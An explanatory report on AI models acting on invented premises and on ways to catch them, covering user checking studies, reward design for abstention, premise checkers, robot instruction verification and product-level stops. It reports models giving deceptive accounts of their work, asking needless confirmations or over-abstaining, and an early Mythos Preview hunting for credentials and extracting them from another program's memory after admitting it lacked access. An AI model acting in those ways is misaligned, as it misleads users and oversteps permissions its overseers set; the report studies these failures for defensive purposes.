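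The models also refused less often when an invented concept had a coherent background. Claude 3 Opus answered 44% of the ordinary questions and 87% of the paragraph-based ones. This is worrying for plans, which usually come with a coherent background. All 13 models are now old, and current ones may recognise fictional concepts more often. Even the old models did better when the researchers asked directly whether a concept was fictional.

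Shared mistakes reduce $d$ in the cost rule. If a second model detects only 20% of the first model's false premises, a two-minute consultation about the three-hour task saves

$$0.05 \times 0.20 \times 180 = 1.8 \text{ minutes},$$

which is less than it costs.

The question a user asks also matters. Madiraju asked models to judge whether the answer followed in worked solutions, some of which contained an invented fact. The largest model marked 29% of those solutions invalid, and the three smaller models marked between 1% and 21%. Asking "Does this follow?" prompts a model to check the steps, which is the check an invented premise is most likely to pass.

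Anthropic recommends a reviewer that starts with a fresh context window and sees only the finished change and the criteria for judging it, so that the first agent's reasoning doesn't influence the review. A fresh reviewer doesn't help if the criteria mention `timeouts.yaml`, because it will also assume the file exists. Anthropic also warns that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound.

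In the dinner example, a second model would help most if it could search the mailbox and the organiser asked it what the venue had written about capacity, without mentioning the limit of 80. It would then base its answer on the emails. The organiser could do the same search in about as much time.

### Whether people check

Users seem to look harder at plans than at individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, but only 3% of its requests for permission to act. Users may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, so the 39% doesn't show how often they find a false premise.

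Anthropic tested how carefully people check permission requests by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study and replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, and Anthropic published the results to support replacing these requests with automatic review. But the artificial setting alone can't easily explain such a large fall in refusals, because it was the same throughout.

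*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) describes a similar decline in checking. Participants said they had a strong habit of verifying AI output, and many checked intermediate results early on, but they checked less in the second half of the session as they hurried to finish. This is another reason to check premises at the start, when people are more likely to be paying attention.

People may also check less when the output looks finished. For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic analysed 9,830 conversations from January 2026. In those where Claude produced something like a document or a program, users were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question its reasoning. These are only correlations, and some users may have tested the program or checked the document outside the conversation, where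 Anthropic could not see it.

Even people who look at the evidence may do so late. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), seven of the 12 people who used an AI tool for a writing task opened the task material only after they had the AI's plan and draft, so they first learned about the task from the AI's version of it. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that some people didn't check a chatbot's answers at all, and others asked the same chatbot to confirm them.

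### Who should do the checking

Telling users to check more may be a poor safeguard if they check so unreliably. It also leaves them to make up for a fault that developers are better placed to fix. Anthropic makes a similar complaint about permission requests, which it says place "the review burden on users". The burden may last a long time. According to the Free Press Journal, OpenAI's Nick Turley said the company would keep advising users to double-check answers until its models were provably more reliable than human experts in every field.

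Users have to do some checks themselves. Only the organiser can decide whether to withdraw an invitation from an old friend, and only Smith knew whether he wanted 72 eggs. But a program can check whether an email exists, and products could run many such checks automatically.

Developers also largely determine how long the remaining checks take. *VerificAgent* (2025) reports an internal study in which experienced reviewers looked for errors in notes an agent had saved for later use. They needed about 72 seconds per note with a spreadsheet and 8.4 seconds with a purpose-built tool. At the rates used above, with 5% of premises false and 80% of those found, a 72-second check saves time on average only if a false premise would waste more than half an hour. For an 8.4-second check, the threshold is three and a half minutes.

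## Training and product design that reduce invented premises

Even with faster checking tools, the user still has to find the false premise. Developers can also train models to report what is missing, and they can build products that stop the work early when the model invents a file or result.

### Rewarding a model for reporting a gap

OpenAI trained the reasoning version of GPT-5 partly on tasks that it couldn't complete, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI removed something important from a request, such as an image, and switched off the model's tools or made them return errors. OpenAI also set coding tasks with an obstacle that the model couldn't get around, such as missing network access.

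The table compares GPT-5 with o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model. OpenAI counts a response as deceptive if it misrepresents what the model did or how it reasoned.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses to coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive responses when browsing tools were broken | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive responses about missing charts | 87% | 9% |
| Abstained when it should have (AbstentionBench) | 44% | 53% |

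The first three tests closely resemble the training tasks. AbstentionBench covers a wider range of vague, ill-posed and unanswerable questions, and the gain on it was only 9 points. The training may have taught the model to handle particular situations more than to report gaps in general, although AbstentionBench may also be harder. None of these measures would show whether a model refused too often.

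The habit can also weaken in a later model. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.2 at first seemed more willing than earlier models to make up answers about missing images. This was partly because some test prompts had strict format rules, such as "Only output an integer", which an honest reply would have broken. Developers can avoid this conflict by allowing a reply such as "no image" in place of the integer.

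In some coding tests, the task didn't match the code GPT-5.2 was working on, and the model tended to write the missing program from scratch. OpenAI considers this arguably benign, because the model made an honest attempt and didn't falsely claim success. Someone who had opened the wrong project would still want to know before the model wrote a new program.

### How rewards for abstaining can fail

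In one common training method, the model answers each question several times, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation.

*TruthRL* (2025) considers a group of two answers, one that abstains and one that makes something up. A two-level reward gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, so both answers get −1 and the model learns nothing from comparing them. A three-level reward gives 0 for abstaining, so the group's average is −0.5 and the normalized advantage is +1 for the abstention and −1 for the invention. In the experiments, the two-level reward quickly drove abstention to nearly zero, while the three-level reward preserved a meaningful amount.

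The three-level reward can also make a model abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) found that many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, especially early in training. Abstaining earns the highest reward in every such group, so the model does it more often. If it abstains on every attempt, all the rewards in a group are 0 and it has nothing to learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives failures like this mathematically and presents them as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal to penalise errors.

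*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) tries to prevent this in search agents by setting the reward for abstaining separately for each question. Abstaining earns $1-p$, where $p$ is an adjusted estimate of the agent's chance of answering correctly. When $p$ is 0.8, answering earns 0.8 on average, but abstaining earns only 0.2. When $p$ is 0.1, abstaining earns 0.9. A penalty lowers the reward for abstaining if training starts to collapse.

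Training a model to handle a request that refers to a missing report should be easier than training it to handle a hard question, because "no report is attached" is the right answer and can earn full marks. Training on each request both with and without the report would keep the model from learning to give that answer every time.

### When a model asks too often

OpenAI treats needless questions as a fault. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) tracks "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" alongside deceptive behaviours, because earlier research had found that GPT-5.1 did this. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists "asks for less guidance" among that model's improvements.

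A model that asks fewer questions can miss more gaps in the information it has. In a test of health conversations, GPT-5.4 asked for much less context than GPT-5.2. It was more precise when it already had enough information, but worse at asking when information might be missing. It still scored higher on the criteria that doctors had agreed on (96.6%, up from 94.5%), so a developer who looked only at that overall score could overlook the weakness.

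A better evaluation measures both failing to ask about vague instructions and asking unnecessarily about clear ones. *CLEAT* (2026), a method for teaching agents when to ask, produced an agent that responded with a question to 85.6% of vague instructions. It decided correctly whether to ask for 83.95% of all instructions, vague and clear. If the test had equal numbers of each, the agent responded with an unnecessary question to about 18% of the clear ones. Other methods that asked about equally often differed considerably in how well they chose when to ask.

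### Checking premises automatically

Instead of relying on the model's own judgement, a developer can add a separate check before it answers. Qin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Let It Hallucinate*, describe a system that works in four steps:

1. It extracts the assumption. A question about whether *The Return of the King* was up for the Best Director Oscar becomes `Nominated("The Return of the King", "Best Director")`, which the researchers call a logical form.
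2. It retrieves evidence from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as pairs of things and the relation between them.
3. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, compares the assumption with the evidence.
4. If they conflict, the system adds a note to the question saying that it contains a false premise, and passes it to the model that will answer.

This requires no retraining and works with models whose internals the developer can't see. The table shows how well the system detected false premises in questions about the arts and in a set of claims based on Wikipedia.

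| Test and method | False premises caught | Sound items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Arts: ask the model directly | 44.4% | 26.7% |
| Arts: graph search with the original question | 88.9% | 13.3% |
| Arts: graph search with the logical form | 94.4% | 1.0% |
| Wikipedia: ask the model directly | 18.8% | 1.5% |
| Wikipedia: text search with the original claim | 96.1% | 38.8% |
| Wikipedia: text search with the logical form | 94.1% | 16.3% |

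Retrieval produced most of the gain in detection, and the logical form mainly reduced false alarms. The search method also matters, because another method caught only 8.9% of the false premises in the arts questions, with or without the logical form.

The false alarms would matter a lot in ordinary use. If 13 of every 100 questions had false premises, the rate mentioned in the previous section, a checker with the best Wikipedia results would raise about 12 justified objections and 14 unjustified ones. With the best arts results, it would raise about 12 justified and one unjustified.

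The effect on final answers was smaller. The system raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 83.8% to 92.4%, but a plain warning that the question might contain a false premise raised it just as much. For Qwen2.5, the system raised accuracy from 92.4% to 95.2%, while the plain warning lowered it to 86.7%. These percentages are all consistent with a test of 105 questions. If the test was that size, five of the six models gained one to three correct answers, and GPT-4o-mini gained nine.

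The third step is usually the weakest. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* found that checkers tend to reject any assumption they can't prove, and that more evidence doesn't always help. With no evidence, Llama-3-8B accepted 22% of the true assumptions about cancer. It accepted 42% with the four most relevant passages, but 16% with every available passage.

A checker therefore needs a way to record that it hasn't found enough evidence. *Audit-of-Understanding* (2025) has the model list what it needs to know to solve a problem and label each item as given, inferred or missing. A second step checks which items have support. If an item is labeled missing, an assistant could ask the user for it instead of telling them they are wrong.

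### Checking an action before it happens

An agent's premises often appear only when it is about to act. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a check on each write (any action that changes something). The model predicts what the write will achieve, lists specific ways the prediction could fail, and only then looks for evidence. Because the model commits to its prediction first, it can't adjust the prediction to fit the evidence.

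In the timeout example, the agent would predict that writing 30 to `config/timeouts.yaml` will make the payment service wait 30 seconds. This could fail, most obviously if the service doesn't read the file. The agent could then search the code for the setting and discover the mistake before it created anything.

The method depends on the model generating that possibility. *Verification Trap* (2026) suggests that the model may not generate it if the checker works from the same premise. In this study, one model wrote several candidate programs and a verifier wrote tests to choose between them. When the prompt contained a false premise, the verifier wrote fewer tests that could expose it.

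In one case, the prompt falsely implied that a list was sorted. The winning program took a shortcut by deciding at the first even number. It scored higher than another candidate on the verifier's tests but lower on a hidden set.

### Robots that reject impossible instructions

Robots provide a simple test of whether training can teach a system to check that an object exists. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) removed a bottle of salad dressing from a simulated scene and told a robot model to pick it up. The model moved the gripper to where the bottle usually stood and closed it on air. It made almost the same movements when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters.

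Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Do What?*, trained a robot model to detect instructions about absent objects, using a method called Instruct-Verify-and-Act (IVA). They started from LLARVA, which takes a camera image, an instruction and the robot's recent joint positions, and predicts its next movements. They then added two kinds of false instruction to its training data:

| False instruction | Example | Correct response |
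|---|---|---|
| Plausible | "Close the blue safe" when there is only a jar | Say there is no safe and ask whether the user means the jar |
| Absurd | "Open the top elephant" when there is a drawer | Say there is no elephant and stop |

The training set had 800 episodes for each task. About 65% of episodes contained plausible false instructions in a tenth of their steps, and about 20% contained absurd ones. The researchers trained the part of the model that produces words and movements, and left unchanged the parts that process images and instructions.

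In tests on nine simulated tasks, with 25 episodes each, IVA detected every plausible false instruction. It detected 100% of the absurd ones on seven tasks and 80% on the other two, an average of 95.6%. The paper's text gives 97.8%, which matches the average across both kinds of instruction. LLARVA without the extra training detected no false instructions.

IVA completed 42.7% of possible tasks and LLARVA 38.7%, a difference well within the margin of error. IVA did better on five tasks, worse on three and the same on one, so there is no clear sign that the new training damaged ordinary performance.

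The overall score is less informative because it averages detection and completion. When the task was to close a jar, IVA detected every false instruction but never closed the jar when the instruction was valid. It still scored 50%, the same score a robot would get by refusing every instruction. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) addresses this by pairing each false instruction with a possible version of the same task. A refusal counts as evidence only if the robot can complete the possible version and stops moving towards the original goal.

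Detection is also harder when a robot can't see everything from one position. *VLN-NF* (2026) sends simulated robots to find objects that aren't there, and they have to explore before concluding that an object is absent. A coding agent has the same problem when it fails to find a file in the first folder it opens. IVA works from a single front view in simple scenes, and Hsieh and colleagues have not tested it on a real robot.

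### Stops built into the product

A model may correctly report an obstacle and then try to get around it. During testing of an early version of Mythos Preview, a user asked it to submit a signed code change. The model said it lacked the credentials, and the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the computer for credentials and tried to extract them from another program's memory. Anthropic says that in such cases the model commonly treats obstacles as something to "bulldoze through" instead of a reason to consult the user.

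Ordinary software can enforce a stop whatever the model decides. Each of these measures catches a different failure:

| Measure | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| List the files the model actually received, and how much of each | A failed or partial upload | A complete file that the model misreports |
| Show the source beside each suggestion | A need with no record behind it | A real record that the assistant misread |
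| Make the agent read a file before writing to it | An assumed file that doesn't exist | A real file that the program never uses |
| Stop when a tool returns an error | A made-up result after a failed call | Wrong or empty data that arrives without an error |

The application has to produce the list of files itself, because a model that invents a report can also claim to have read it. Hetzscholdt proposes such lists, called "ingestion receipts", in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (2026). The essay, which names Claude as its writer, makes a reasonable case for them but does not test them.

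Evidence for the other measures is indirect. In HALO and *Agent-Diff*, agents tended to do better when they had looked up the relevant information. This is consistent with the case for showing sources and reading first, but it doesn't test either measure. GPT-5's results with broken browsing tools show that a model can learn to report a failure, but they don't show how well an automatic stop works.

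A developer could test each measure by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without it. The test should also count the useful work that the measure blocks. An agent sometimes has to create new files, so a rule that requires reading first needs a separate command for creating them. With such a command, the timeout agent would have had to state that `timeouts.yaml` was new.

### Asking or proceeding on a stated assumption

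Suppose a user asks a research agent for a report on "the new pension rules" without naming a country. The agent could ask which country the user means, or it could state that it is assuming the United Kingdom and write 20 pages. Researchers disagree about whether the second response is a mistake.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write long research reports, sorts responses by whether the agent asks about missing information, states an assumption and proceeds, or shows no sign of recognising the gap. It counts a stated assumption as recognition. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark that removes information from long tasks, is stricter. It flags an agent for false confidence if the agent should have been uncertain but "states or demonstrates assumptions without seeking validation". The agent that assumed the United Kingdom could therefore be credited with recognising the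 gap in the first study but flagged for false confidence in the second.

The timing of the statement explains part of the disagreement. If the assumption first appears at the top of a finished report, the user can see why the report is wrong, but only after the agent has done the work.

The time it takes to get an answer matters too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the user meant another country, and that a report on the wrong one would waste 15 minutes. Guessing then wastes 1.5 minutes on average. A question takes perhaps 20 seconds if the user is at the keyboard, so the agent should ask. If the user has gone to bed, a question could delay the report until morning, and a stated assumption is probably better. This reasoning doesn't apply to actions the user can't undo, such as moving the money in a pension.

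A single rule for every product would therefore work badly. OpenAI used to train its computer-use models to follow one policy on when to ask for confirmation. It trained GPT-5.4 to follow a company policy for high-risk actions and a second policy that each developer can set. For example, a developer could require confirmation before a purchase but let the agent choose a file name without asking.

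Benchmarks that score only finished tasks can reward the wrong choice, because an agent that stops to ask hasn't finished. *AM-Bench* (2026) gives agents complete and incomplete versions of the same tasks, and waiting for a necessary answer can count as appropriate. It also evaluates more than the average success rate. An agent that succeeds in one of three runs on every task has the same average as one that always succeeds on a third of the tasks, although the first may just be guessing differently each time.

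Often the agent should look for the missing information rather than ask for it or assume it. *AM-Bench* doesn't count an agent's own checks as requests for clarification. The timeout agent didn't need to ask where the setting was, because it could search the code. But the pension agent can't look up which country the user has in mind unless an earlier message or a file mentions it.

A question also helps only if the user knows the answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studies which questions users can answer in software tasks, and which missing details most affect whether the work succeeds. A developer who wants a longer timeout may not know where the service keeps the setting. If the agent invents a path and asks, "Shall I change it in `config/timeouts.yaml`?", the developer may say yes without realizing that the file doesn't exist.
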